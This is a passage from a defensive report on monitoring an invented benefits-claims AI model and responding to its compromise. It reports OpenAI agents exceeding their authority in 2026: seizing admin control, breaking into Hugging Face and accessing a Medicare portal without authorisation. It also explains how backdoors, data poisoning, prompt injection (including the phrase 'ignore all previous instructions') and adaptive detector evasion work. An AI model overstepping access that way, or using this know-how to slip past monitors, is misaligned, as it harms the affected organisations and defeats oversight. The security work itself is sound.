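The new rules come closer to requiring tests of the model's behaviour. A model that misroutes claims is plainly not "operating as intended", so a provider that took the phrase seriously would run such tests. But the rules never mention models, and a provider could argue that comparing server settings every 14 days was enough. NIST's outline for predictive AI doesn't fill this gap. It has sample entries for real-time analysis and for detecting denial-of-service attacks, but it only proposes to include the controls on continuous monitoring (CA-7) and reviewing logs (AU-6).

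### A monitoring plan for the claims assistant

The agency therefore has to write its own plan. The thresholds in this one are invented, and the agency should adjust them after a month or two of normal operation.

| Signal | Method | Frequency | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of weights and configuration | Software compares the model files, system instructions and tool permissions with a signed list held on another system | At every load, and hourly while the model runs | Any mismatch | Platform team |
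| Behaviour check | Staff compare the model's routing of 400 freshly drawn claims with the correct answers | Daily, with a monthly review of the errors | 372 or fewer correct in a day; an average below 95.3% over 20 days; five errors in a month that share an unusual phrase and a wrong team | Claims quality team, which reports alarms to the security team |
| Input and output logs | A detector looks for injected instructions in each claim; ordinary code checks each summary | Every claim | Any alert, with priority for claims that set off two signals | Security analyst |
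| Tool calls outside the expected pattern | The case-record system logs each request from the assistant's account | Every request | Any refused request; more than ten lookups for one claim | Security operations centre |
| Query patterns that suggest extraction | Software compares the queries from each staff account and searches outputs for protected text | Every output, with a daily count of queries | 20 near-identical queries in a day; any detail from a planted case note; 30 consecutive words of the system instructions | Security operations centre |
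| Changes to retrieval sources | Software records each edit and counts how many claims retrieve each page | Every edit, with a weekly count | An edit from an unapproved account; a page whose count triples in a week | Benefits policy team |
| Vendor version notices | Software compares the version reported with each translation against the approved one; staff check a sample of translations | Every translation, with a sample of 20 documents a day | Any unapproved version; any changed fact | System owner |

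Hashes produce very few false alarms, so staff can act on a single mismatch.

The record of tool calls should come from the case-record system because an attacker who controls the model also controls the model's reports about itself. The limit of ten lookups helps detect behaviour that the permissions allow but that isn't necessary for the job.

Searching the model's outputs for text that should never appear in them is a more reliable way to detect extraction than counting queries. Counting would catch only clumsy attempts, because a few questions can be enough and nobody would notice them from a staff account. The agency could add a few invented case notes, with invented names, the next time it fine-tunes the model. If one of those names turned up in a summary, the model would be revealing its training data. SI-20, the control on planting marked data, supports this approach. The invented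 notes need a reviewer's approval like any others, and staff must not mistake them for tampering.

The count of retrievals is meant to catch a planted document that an attacker has worded to match as many claims as possible. A new benefit rule would also cause a sudden rise in the count, so the policy team can judge better than the security team whether the rise makes sense.

### What a daily behaviour check can detect

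The claims assistant routed 96% of claims correctly when the official authorised it. If staff draw 400 new claims each day and the model hasn't changed, the measured accuracy will still vary by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is:

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 400) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 percentage point.

A common rule is to raise an alarm when accuracy falls three standard errors below its expected value. Here that threshold is about 93%, so the alarm sounds when the model gets 372 or fewer of the 400 claims right. An unchanged model would score that low on about 0.34% of days, so the agency should expect slightly less than one false alarm in a year of 250 working days.

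The check catches large changes quickly. If the true accuracy fell to 90%, the alarm would sound on the first day about 98% of the time. If it fell to 94%, the daily chance of an alarm would be about 23%, so detection would take four or five days on average. A fall to 95% could go unnoticed for weeks. To detect smaller changes, staff can average the results of 20 days, or 8,000 claims. The standard error then falls to about 0.2 points and the threshold rises to 95.3%, so a month of results would usually be enough to detect a fall to 95%.

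A backdoor with a rare trigger would barely change any of these figures. If it misrouted 500 of the year's 500,000 claims, the daily sample would contain an average of 0.4 triggered claims, in addition to the 16 errors that staff already expect.

The errors are more informative than the score. Over 20 working days, the sample would contain about 320 ordinary errors and 8 caused by the backdoor. Those 8 claims would all contain the same phrase and go to the same wrong team, so a monthly review that groups errors might well find them. But if a dishonest claimant used the trigger only ten times a year, the sample would contain one such claim about every six months. Neither the score nor the review would expose it, so the agency would have to depend on protecting the case notes and on caseworkers checking the routing.

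The claims have to be new because an attacker who obtained a fixed test set could make sure an altered model passed it. A small fixed set is still useful alongside the new claims because an unchanged model should give nearly the same answers to it every day. Several answers changing at once suggests that somebody has changed the model or its instructions.

At three minutes a claim, another invented figure, labelling 400 claims a day would take 20 hours of staff time. The people labelling the sample must work without seeing the model's advice. For the same reason, the agency should not treat the team that eventually handled a claim as the correct answer, because caseworkers who saw the model's advice may simply have followed it, and the label would then repeat the model's mistake. If staff can label only 80 claims a day, the standard error rises to 2.2 points, the daily alarm threshold falls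 to about 89%, and the check becomes useful mainly over a week or more.

### Why most injection alerts will be false

The claims assistant receives about 10 hostile documents a year, according to the invented estimate in its risk assessment. Suppose the agency installs a detector that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary claims. With 500,000 claims a year, it will raise about 500 false alerts. The share of alerts that are real is:

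8 / (8 + 500) ≈ 1.6%.

On a test set of 1,000 hostile claims and 1,000 ordinary ones, the detector would raise 800 correct alerts and one false one, so more than 99% of its alerts would be real. That share falls sharply in service because hostile documents are so rare. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for the false-alarm rate rather than for overall accuracy. The buyer should also measure that rate by running the detector on last year's claims, because benefit letters contain many sentences, such as "please disregard my previous letter", that a detector could easily mistake for an attack.

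The workload is manageable at this rate. The agency would receive about two alerts each working day, which would take an analyst about an hour at 30 minutes each. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be 20 alerts a day and 10 hours of work, more than one person could do. The rate applies to each item the detector examines, so if it examined each document separately and the average claim had three, the 500 false alerts would become 1,500.

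Keeping the analyst attentive is harder than finding the hour for the work. A real alert would arrive about once every six weeks, after more than 60 false ones, and by then the analyst may be closing alerts out of habit. The security team can occasionally send harmless test letters through the system and record how many the analyst recognises. Staff would need to mark the test claims so that nobody pays them.

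The agency can also have software send every flagged claim to a caseworker, who processes it without the assistant, so that the response doesn't depend on the analyst. False alerts then add only two claims a day of manual work. The low share of real alerts is a minor problem if an alert only means that a person reads the letter, though it would be a serious one if every alert started an investigation. The agency should check that flagged claims don't wait longer than others, since nearly all of these claimants have done nothing wrong.

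### Combining signals

An analyst can use a second signal to decide which alerts to investigate first. The detector checks for the cause of an attack, so the second signal should be an effect, such as a summary that cites no page of a document the claimant uploaded. Suppose such summaries occur in 1% of ordinary claims and 50% of hostile ones, and that the two signals are independent.

| Rule for raising an alert | False alerts a year | Hostile documents caught, of 10 | Share of alerts that are real |
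|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| Both signals | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| Either signal | About 5,500 | 9 | 0.2% |

If the agency requires both signals, nearly half the alerts are real, but it misses six of the ten hostile documents. Accepting either signal catches nine and produces 22 alerts a day. The agency can instead vary its response by signal. It can investigate claims that set off both signals on the same day, send those that set off only the detector to a caseworker, and review a random sample of those that set off only the second signal.

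The figures for both signals depend heavily on the signals being independent. Garbled text in a badly scanned letter might trigger the detector, and the letter might also be impossible for the model to cite. If many false alerts had this cause, the two signals would often occur together for harmless reasons, and staff would have far more than five false alerts to investigate.

### How well detectors withstand attackers

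An 80% catch rate is optimistic against an attacker who adapts, since adaptive attacks usually got past all four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025. If the claims assistant's detector caught only one of ten hostile documents, it would still raise 500 false alerts, and about one alert in 500 would be real.

The 2025 EchoLeak attack targeted a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot. Aim Security reported that the attack email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions because its wording seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system. The same technique would suit a benefits letter, since such a letter is meant to address a person.

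The attack software in the 2025 tests had access to the detector's confidence score, so the agency should keep such scores from claimants and most staff. A claimant might still notice that some letters lead to a slower decision, but that would reveal much less than a score.

These results also affect how the agency should estimate the benefit of a detector. A detector that catches 8 of 10 hostile documents will probably reduce successful attacks by less than 80%, because the documents it misses are more likely to come from practised attackers, who are also more likely to fool the model. The expected number of successful attacks would fall from 0.5 a year to 0.1 only if the missed documents were no more likely to fool the model than the others. The agency should therefore leave the rating in its risk assessment unchanged until testers who know the detector have tried to get past it.

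### Attacks on the monitoring itself

DoD warns that attackers can use monitoring against the defender by sending queries or data that make an AI system more expensive to monitor. They could do this to the claims assistant with little effort. Suppose a web forum advises claimants to add "ignore all previous instructions" to their letters to get paid faster. If 1% of claimants followed the advice, the detector would raise another 20 alerts a day, and any carefully worded letter from a serious attacker would wait in the same queue.

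Staff facing a backlog of alerts will want to make the detector less sensitive, which is what an attacker needs. It is better to group alerts with nearly identical text, so that an analyst reviews one alert from each group, and to require a second person's approval for any change to a threshold. The plan should also set a limit, such as 15 unreviewed alerts, above which the backlog counts as a security event. FedRAMP's new rules support this approach by requiring providers to treat failures in their detection process as vulnerabilities.

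Some detectors are language models, and a very long document could occupy one for minutes. A limit on length and processing time solves this only if any document over the limit goes to a caseworker. If the software instead passes it to the assistant unchecked, an attacker can avoid the detector by adding pages.

DoD also describes attackers who flood a system with junk data, called chaff, to influence its outputs. Chaff wouldn't change the claims model's weights, because the model doesn't learn from daily claims. But it could affect a monitoring tool that recalculates what is normal from recent claims. An attacker could raise the number of lookups per claim a little each week until a harmful number counted as normal. Thresholds should therefore be based on the behaviour that the official authorised, and change only when somebody approves a new baseline.

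### Limits on logging personal information

To investigate an alert, staff need to know exactly what the model read and wrote. But if the agency logs all of that, it creates a second copy of 500,000 claims a year, including medical letters and bank details, in a system that security staff and perhaps contractors can search. The log could become a more attractive target than the case records.

The agency can reduce the danger by keeping two logs. A small permanent log would hold the version of the model and its instructions, the identifier and hash of each document, every tool request and the results of each check. The full text would go into a restricted store and be deleted after, say, 90 days unless an alert puts it on hold. Analysts would see the small log by default and would have to record a reason before opening the full text.

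Deleting logs can remove evidence that staff later need. A claimant who planted false text in a case record might benefit from it a year later, long after the log of the original claim had been deleted. The hash would let staff confirm whether a surviving copy was the document the model read, but they couldn't recover the text from the hash. Keeping everything for years would help with such cases but would reduce every claimant's privacy, so the senior privacy official should help decide how long to keep the logs. DoD's guide links the monitoring of deployed systems to M-21-31, a White House memorandum that sets minimum retention periods for event logs. A civilian agency should check which parts of its logs the memorandum covers.

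Using real claims in the daily behaviour check raises the same concern. NIST's outline proposes SI-12(2), which calls for minimising personal information in testing, training and research. Staff can remove names and account numbers from the sample, but if they remove too much, it will no longer resemble the claims the model handles. The agency should also run the injection detector on its own servers, because sending every letter to an outside detection service would disclose more personal information than most of the attacks the service might prevent.

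### What a customer can see of a vendor's model

The agency can observe the text it sends to the translation model, the text that comes back, how long each translation takes, and the version identifier if the vendor agrees to supply one. It has no hashes, tool logs or view of the model's instructions. The vendor reports the identifier itself, and an intruder who replaced the model could leave the identifier unchanged.

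Staff can test the translations directly by sending some documents with known correct translations each day and asking a qualified translator to check some real ones. Suppose an intruder changes a date in one of every 200 documents. If the translator checks 20 real documents a day and compares every date with the original, staff will find an altered one about every ten working days. Known documents take less work to check, but staff should change them regularly because an intruder could recognise a repeated document and leave its translation unaltered.

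Federal customers are losing some control over vendors' changes. Under the playbook, the agency's authorising official had to review and approve the addition of a model to an approved AI service. Now the provider can add the model and notify the agency afterwards. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, written for the 20x pilot, authorising officials should account for the risk that providers will make changes. Coalfire's *Inside FedRAMP's 2026 Preview* reports that providers can also make emergency changes quickly and notify customers later. The agency's first warning of a change may therefore come when its software detects an unapproved version identifier.

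The agency may also find it harder to ask for more information. In a May 2026 preview of the vulnerability rules, FedRAMP told agencies not to request vulnerability information beyond what the rules require unless the agency's head or a delegate determines there is a demonstrable need. An agency that makes such a request must notify FedRAMP. The system owner should therefore write the version identifier, the notice of model changes and permission to send test documents into the contract before signing it, while the vendor still has a reason to agree.

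## Responding when a model may be compromised

The claims assistant, the invented benefits system, has run its current model for 60 working days when the monthly review of errors raises an alarm. Five misrouted claims contain the same unusual phrase, and all five went to the same wrong team, as they would if the model had a backdoor. At 2,000 claims a day, the model has handled 120,000 claims, and any of them might need a second look. (All the claims assistant's figures here are invented.)

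NIST's guide to handling incidents, SP 800-61, doesn't give a detailed procedure for such a case. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, its third revision, explain that the details now change too often, and vary too much between technologies, for one document to cover. They offer general recommendations instead, so the agency has to write its own steps for a model:

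1. Decide whether the evidence warrants action.
2. Cut the model's permissions, then switch it off if necessary.
3. Preserve the weights, instructions, logs and retrieved documents.
4. Revoke every credential that the model or its server could reach.
5. Restore a version that staff have good reason to trust.
6. Review past decisions.
7. Report the incident. Some deadlines start when staff first identify it, so this step runs alongside the others.

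### Deciding whether to act

Nelson and colleagues use the statutory definition of an incident, which covers violations of security policy and anything that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The agency can therefore declare an incident before it knows the cause, even if it later finds that the model exceeded its instructions with no attacker involved.

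They advise organisations to set criteria for declaring an incident and apply them to what staff know and assume. For the claims assistant, a mismatched hash could count as an incident immediately, while five matching errors could count as a suspected incident that staff test the same day.

To run the test, staff insert the phrase into 50 ordinary claims and process them on an isolated copy of the model. They also rerun the five misrouted claims without the phrase. If 45 of the 50 claims go to the same wrong team, and the five go to the right ones, the phrase is causing the errors. That wouldn't prove an attack, because the model may have learned an innocent association from an old benefit scheme whose case notes used the phrase. Staff should check which notes contain it and who edited them. If the phrase has no effect, the model could still have a backdoor that needs a second condition,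 such as a particular type of claim.

### Cutting permissions before switching the model off

The agency can limit the harm without waiting for the test. An on-call analyst can remove the assistant's write access within minutes and restore it just as quickly if the alarm is false. Switching the model off takes far more staff time, because staff must take over its work. The table is based on assumed times for a caseworker: 30 seconds to approve and save a summary, 3 minutes to route a claim by hand and 6 minutes to read the original documents instead of a summary.

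| Measure | Harm that could continue | Extra staff time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Remove write access | Caseworkers may act on false summaries or wrong routing advice | 17 hours |
| Hide the routing advice as well | Summaries may leave out facts | 117 hours |
| Switch the model off | None from new claims | 300 hours |

Removing write access wouldn't stop the suspected backdoor, which does its harm through routing advice, so the agency should also hide that advice on the first day. It should switch the model off if the test confirms that the phrase causes the errors.

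Revoking permissions first also protects evidence. Switching the server off would erase the weights in its memory, which may differ from the files on its disk if an intruder changed only one copy. The permissions belong to the case-record system, so staff can revoke them without touching the server. DoD similarly assigns response and recovery to the infrastructure that hosts a model.

If the alarm suggests that a model file is running malicious code, staff should isolate the server from the network first, because the code could be collecting credentials. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which CISA and five other agencies helped write, recommends having a way to cut off all inbound connections in a major incident. The agency running the model should be able to block outbound connections too, since stolen data would leave that way.

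Investigators sometimes want to watch an attacker without intervening. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous and advise consulting lawyers first. A safer option is for the agency to keep accepting claims that contain the phrase but send them to a caseworker, so that a dishonest claimant sees no difference.

### Preserving evidence and revoking credentials

The agency should protect the text of the claims first. The oldest claims arrived 60 working days ago, or about 84 calendar days, and their full text is due for deletion after 90 days under the monitoring plan. The agency has less than a week to put a hold on the stored text before it starts losing evidence.

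Staff should then copy the weights in memory and on disk, the system instructions, the logs, the case notes with their edit history, and the retrieved documents as they were when the model read them, since a page of benefit rules, for example, may have changed. They should hash each copy and store it where nobody can alter it. NSA recommends such storage for logs. It also recommends automatically and irretrievably deleting items such as training models and keys after some processes, so staff should suspend any such deletion until the investigation ends.

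The copied weights need the same protection as the case notes. If a caseworker altered the notes, a prosecution is possible, so the agency should record everyone who handles the evidence. Nelson and colleagues advise telling human resources about malicious insiders. Nobody who edited the suspect notes should take part in the investigation.

Staff should list the credentials that the model and its server could reach, then revoke them, because the agency doesn't yet know whether the backdoor only misroutes claims or also makes use of credentials. For the claims assistant, these include the service account's login, the temporary credentials for individual claims and the login for the translation service. Staff should also replace any key that the server could use to issue new credentials. Otherwise, an attacker who copied the key could issue new credentials after staff had revoked the old ones.

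### When rollback fails

NSA advises organisations to keep a hashed, encrypted copy of every model release and to prepare to return quickly to the "last known good state". DoD adds that containers, which package software with everything it needs to run, can make it easier to roll a model back.

It is hard to know which state was good, because the agency may have approved a poisoned model without realising it. If the agency fine-tuned the previous version on an earlier copy of the same case notes, and the caseworker had already altered them, both versions have the backdoor. Staff can also run the 50-claim test on the previous version and rule it out if the result is bad. A good result is encouraging, but staff should also check the edit history, because the model may have learned a second trigger from the altered notes.

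Whether rollback works depends on what the attacker changed.

| Cause | Does an earlier version help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaced the weights on the server | Yes | Reload the approved files after closing the intruder's route |
| Someone edited the system instructions | Yes | Restore the approved instructions and keep the weights |
| A claimant's letter contained hidden instructions | No, because the model did not change | Correct the affected records and tighten permissions or input checks |
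| Someone planted false text in a retrieved document | No, unless staff restore the document too | Remove the text and any summaries that repeat it |
| A caseworker altered the case notes | Only if the agency trained that version on clean notes | Otherwise, clean the notes and retrain |
| The base model has a backdoor | No, if every version uses that base model | Choose a different base model, then fine-tune and assess it |
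| An intruder changed the vendor's model | The agency cannot restore it | Suspend the service until the vendor explains the change, or switch vendors |

If the agency has no version trained on clean notes, the only way to keep using this base model is to retrain it. Staff should start from the untouched copy. Training the poisoned model further on clean notes would be quicker, but in laboratory tests backdoors have survived further training, and the agency would have no reliable way to confirm that this one was gone.

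Staff should clean the notes carefully, because even a small share of poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a model. They should compare each note's hash with that of the copy in an old backup, and restore any note that changed without a good reason. They should also consider leaving out every note the suspect edited, even if most look normal, because losing 1,000 sound notes out of 40,000 would probably matter less than keeping a few dozen poisoned ones.

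NSA recommends a full evaluation before an organisation redeploys a changed model. If cleaning and retraining take a week and testing takes two, the claims assistant will be off for at least three weeks. The authorising official should approve its return to service, because the incident has changed the evidence behind the original authorisation.

### Reviewing 120,000 past decisions

Checking all 120,000 claims at 10 minutes each would take 20,000 hours, or 25 weeks for a team of 20. Most of those claims probably did not contain the trigger, and the agency can use its logs to decide which ones to check.

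The organisation already knows the correct team for 24,000 of the claims, because the daily behaviour check labelled 400 a day. For the rest, staff can search the stored text for the phrase and close variants. They can also rerun the claims on a comparison model that never trained on the suspect notes, such as the untouched base model, and see where its routing differs from the advice in the log. If investigators suspect the base model itself, the comparison model should come from another developer.

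| Group | Claims | Claims that staff review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct team already known from the behaviour check | 24,000 | None, beyond correcting known errors |
| Contains the phrase or a close variant | 300 | 300 |
| Comparison model chose a different team | 9,570 | 9,570 |
| Both models chose the team that received the misrouted claims, and the agency paid more than $10,000 | 1,130 | 1,130 |
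| All other claims | 85,000 | 3,000, chosen at random |
| Total | 120,000 | 14,000 |

Reviewing 14,000 claims takes about 2,300 hours, or three weeks for the same team. The random sample tests whether the other searches missed anything. If none of the 3,000 sampled claims shows signs of the backdoor, the 95% upper limit on the share affected is about 0.1%, or 85 of the 85,000 claims. The authorising official has to decide whether that is low enough. If any sampled claim shows signs of the backdoor, staff should look for a second trigger before they rely on the sorting in the table.

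Staff will also find ordinary errors, which they should correct and count separately. Misrouted claims look much alike whatever the cause, so reviewers should compare them for shared phrases, claimants or document sources. These groups cover only routing. If the investigation suggests that the model also wrote false summaries, staff will need to review the 24,000 labelled claims again, because nobody checked their summaries.

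Staff should first review payments that haven't yet gone out, since stopping a payment is easier than recovering it. They should review refused claims next, because those claimants may be going without money they need. Until the review ends, the agency should keep summaries from those 60 days out of the records that any model retrieves.

The security plan's narrow permissions make the review much smaller, and reviewers can use the case-record system's log to confirm that those permissions were enforced. If the assistant's account had been able to change every record, the review would also have had to cover people who made no claim during the 60 days.

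### Working without the model

The contingency plan must provide 300 hours of work a day, or about 38 people working eight hours each, on top of the 20 people doing the review. If the agency can find only 25 people for new claims, they will process about 1,330 a day. The backlog will grow by about 670 claims a day and reach 10,000 after three weeks.

The plan should say which staff will route claims while the assistant is off, where they will come from, and which claims they will handle first, such as those from people with no other income. These staff need written routing rules that don't depend on the assistant, and a way to translate documents if the vendor's service is off too. After an agency has used the assistant for two years, few people there may remember how to route claims, so it should rehearse by switching the assistant off for a day each year.

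A growing backlog will also create pressure to bring the model back early. Nelson and colleagues recommend criteria for starting recovery, and the agency should agree on them with the official before an incident, when nobody is waiting for a payment.

### Containment in the Hugging Face incident

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded their authority. No outsider had altered the models, so these were not model compromises as defined here. OpenAI still had to notice the problem, stop every copy of the models and tell the people affected, as the operator of a compromised model would.

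The first incident began during tests of the models' hacking ability. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI gives this sequence. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. The responders took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

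OpenAI had preserved evidence, revoked credentials and fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but it restored service too early because it hadn't understood the cause. According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders didn't yet see the significance of the agents' messages to one another. For the claims assistant, the equivalent mistake would be to block the one known phrase and switch the poisoned model back on.

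Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its part in it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found stolen credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after. Nelson and colleagues advise taking outside reports of possible incidents seriously. An organisation should also search its own logs when a connected company reports an attack, even if nobody has accused it of involvement.

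Two later events support specific steps in the procedure. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to create new administrator credentials. OpenAI reported that the responsible family of models was shut down by 23 July, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The inventory should therefore list every copy of a model, including those on test servers and in converted formats.

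Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes both the decision of 27 June and the response after 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI more cautiously accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

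It now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a system, isolate it, notify others or approve its return. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically if staff don't answer an alert promptly. The agency could copy both ideas by letting the on-call analyst cut the assistant's permissions without asking anyone, and having software cut them if nobody responds within, say, 30 minutes.

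### Reporting in the Medicare incident

The second incident did less damage but exposed more problems with reporting. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said it had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

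Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
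| 11 September | Staff find the email about 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learned of the incident nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticising OpenAI's delay. He also said investigators would ask why government systems had failed to detect the access.

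Each delay had a different cause. OpenAI took weeks to discover the access and then at least 29 days to report it. It emailed its report to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay. To avoid the later delays, an agency needs a contact point staffed around the clock and a rule about who tells senior officials.

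In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, though it didn't publish the findings. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty to report and sets no start date.

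### Whom the agency tells, and what vendors must tell it

Nelson and colleagues divide communication about incidents into four kinds: coordinating the response, formally notifying those affected, informing the public, and sharing information that might help others. For the claims assistant, staff should tell the authorising official and the senior privacy official at once. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to report incidents to CISA, and major ones to Congress within seven days. Claimants need to know if the model exposed their details or caused a wrong decision.

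Information sharing is usually voluntary. CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, explains how organisations can share information about AI incidents and weaknesses with CISA, but does not require them to. The details worth sharing depend on the cause. If the backdoor came from the base model, other users urgently need the file's hash and the trigger phrase. If it came from the affected agency's own case notes, the hash would help nobody else, but a description of how the caseworker altered the notes might.

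The agency also depends on its translation vendor for warnings. NSA recommends considering CISA's goals for reporting incidents and disclosing vulnerabilities as a basis for contract terms with data suppliers. DoD also recommends putting security requirements into contracts. If a contract requires only that "the vendor will notify the agency of security breaches", the vendor can decide whether a changed model counts as a breach and when the time for notifying the agency begins.

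A better clause would read, "The vendor will telephone the agency's security operations centre within 24 hours of suspecting that anyone has altered, stolen or gained influence over the translation model, its instructions or its training data, or that the model has acted outside its instructions. The vendor will state the affected versions and dates, preserve its logs and keep calling until a named officer confirms receipt." The deadline runs from suspicion because proof may take weeks. Vendors may resist this wording because it will produce some false alarms.

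Such a clause can't make a vendor report something it hasn't noticed, so the agency still has to test the translations itself. It also binds only companies that have a contract with the agency. The Medicare portal's agency was the target of OpenAI's agent, not a customer, so a notification clause would not have covered it. Only a legal duty to report, or a decision by the operator to come forward, would ensure that such an organisation hears about an incident it failed to detect.

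## Doing the same work under commercial, British and European rules

The authorisation process binds US federal agencies. A private insurer, a British council or a German benefits office could run a system like the claims assistant, this report's fictional benefits system, without an authorising official or a moderate baseline. It would still face the same attacks and have to do the same work. The EU AI Act will make some of that work a legal duty. ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports give customers an outside assessment of how well a company does it, and voluntary guidance from NIST, the British government and industry adds detail.

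### Who accepts the risk

In the federal process, a named official accepts the remaining risk of one system, whereas certification examines how an organisation manages information security. ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, requires an organisation to decide what its security management covers, assess the risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct faults. A certification body checks a sample of the evidence and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a visit each year.

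ISO/IEC 27001 requires "risk owners" to approve the plan for treating risks and accept the risks that remain. The certifier mainly checks that they followed the organisation's own method, and doesn't take responsibility for the result. In a company with 200 systems, one manager might accept the risk of all customer-service software in a single line of a register, and the certifier might never look at that line.

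A company can fix this with little work by having a named executive sign a short statement for each model that can change records or affect decisions about people. The statement should describe what a compromised model could do, what testing couldn't establish and when the executive's acceptance of the risk expires. This fits within ISO/IEC 27001, and the certifier can check that the statements exist.

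### What certifiers and auditors examine

ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls. An organisation compares its own choices with the list and explains any omissions in a statement of applicability. The controls on inventories, configuration, changes and suppliers are broad enough to cover model weights and system instructions, but the standard doesn't mention either. A company could therefore be certified even if its inventory includes its servers but not its models.

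ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to managing AI, and organisations can be certified against it too. According to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a reference page with no named author, the standard has 38 controls and leaves technical security to ISO/IEC 27001. Its controls include data origin, testing and event logs. An auditor could use them to ask where the claims assistant's 40,000 case notes came from, but would need ISO/IEC 27001 to ask who could alter them. A company that relies on certification for model security therefore needs both certifications, with the model in the scope of each.

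The newest ISO standard, ISO/IEC 27090, deals directly with model compromise. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026 to address security threats to AI systems. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultancy's commentary, the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen attacks, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, covering their consequences and how to detect and mitigate them. The standard offers guidance rather than requirements, so a vendor can say it follows the standard but can't point to a certificate.

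The consultancy objects that the standard largely omits accidents and insiders. For the claims assistant, that would leave out the caseworker who alters case notes before fine-tuning, one of the most plausible attackers in its threat model. An organisation that builds its threat model from ISO/IEC 27090 should add its own staff as possible attackers.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and the controls it operates. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges the design of those controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.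 The criteria are general, so the accountant will test controls over model weights only if the company has included them in that description.

The AI Controls Matrix, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, is more specific, with controls in 18 domains and separate guidelines for companies that develop models and companies that build on them. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. Assessors should have AI expertise and use adversarial testing where applicable. The evidence should link each deployed system to a model version and its training data. After a developer fixes a fault, follow-up checks may include attacking the model again. The matrix is voluntary, and the alliance's public register accepts both self-assessments and outside assessments, so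 a buyer should check which kind a vendor has.

### What a buyer can infer about a vendor's model

Suppose the claims assistant's translation vendor offers an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering January to June 2026. The agency reads them in October. (These details are invented.)

If the certificate's scope includes the translation service, the agency can infer that the vendor has a working security programme that an outsider checks every year. If the SOC 2 report describes a control requiring a second person to approve every model change, and the accountant found no exceptions, the agency can infer that the vendor usually followed that rule. Both matter because an intruder is less likely to replace the weights at a company that controls its changes.

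The agency can't infer from the report that the accountant checked every change. If the vendor made 500 changes in the six months and the accountant sampled 25, a given unauthorised change had only a 5% chance of being in the sample. The report also doesn't cover a model the vendor introduced in August. And good change control doesn't show that the model's training data was clean.

The scope of a SOC 2 report may exclude the model. Many vendors build their products on another company's model, and the report can leave out a supplier's controls, which accountants call the carve-out method. The vendor's report might therefore cover its website and customer accounts while the model runs elsewhere. The report will also list controls that customers must operate themselves. If one of these is "customers verify translations before relying on them", the vendor's good result depends partly on work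 that the agency may not be doing.

The agency should therefore ask for the full SOC 2 report and the statement of applicability, and put four questions to the vendor:

- Do the certificate and the report cover the model, its instructions and the environment where somebody trained it?
- Which company runs the model, and does the report include that company's controls?
- Which model versions were in service during the audit period, and which is in service now?
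- Did anybody attack the model as part of the audit, and may the agency see the results?

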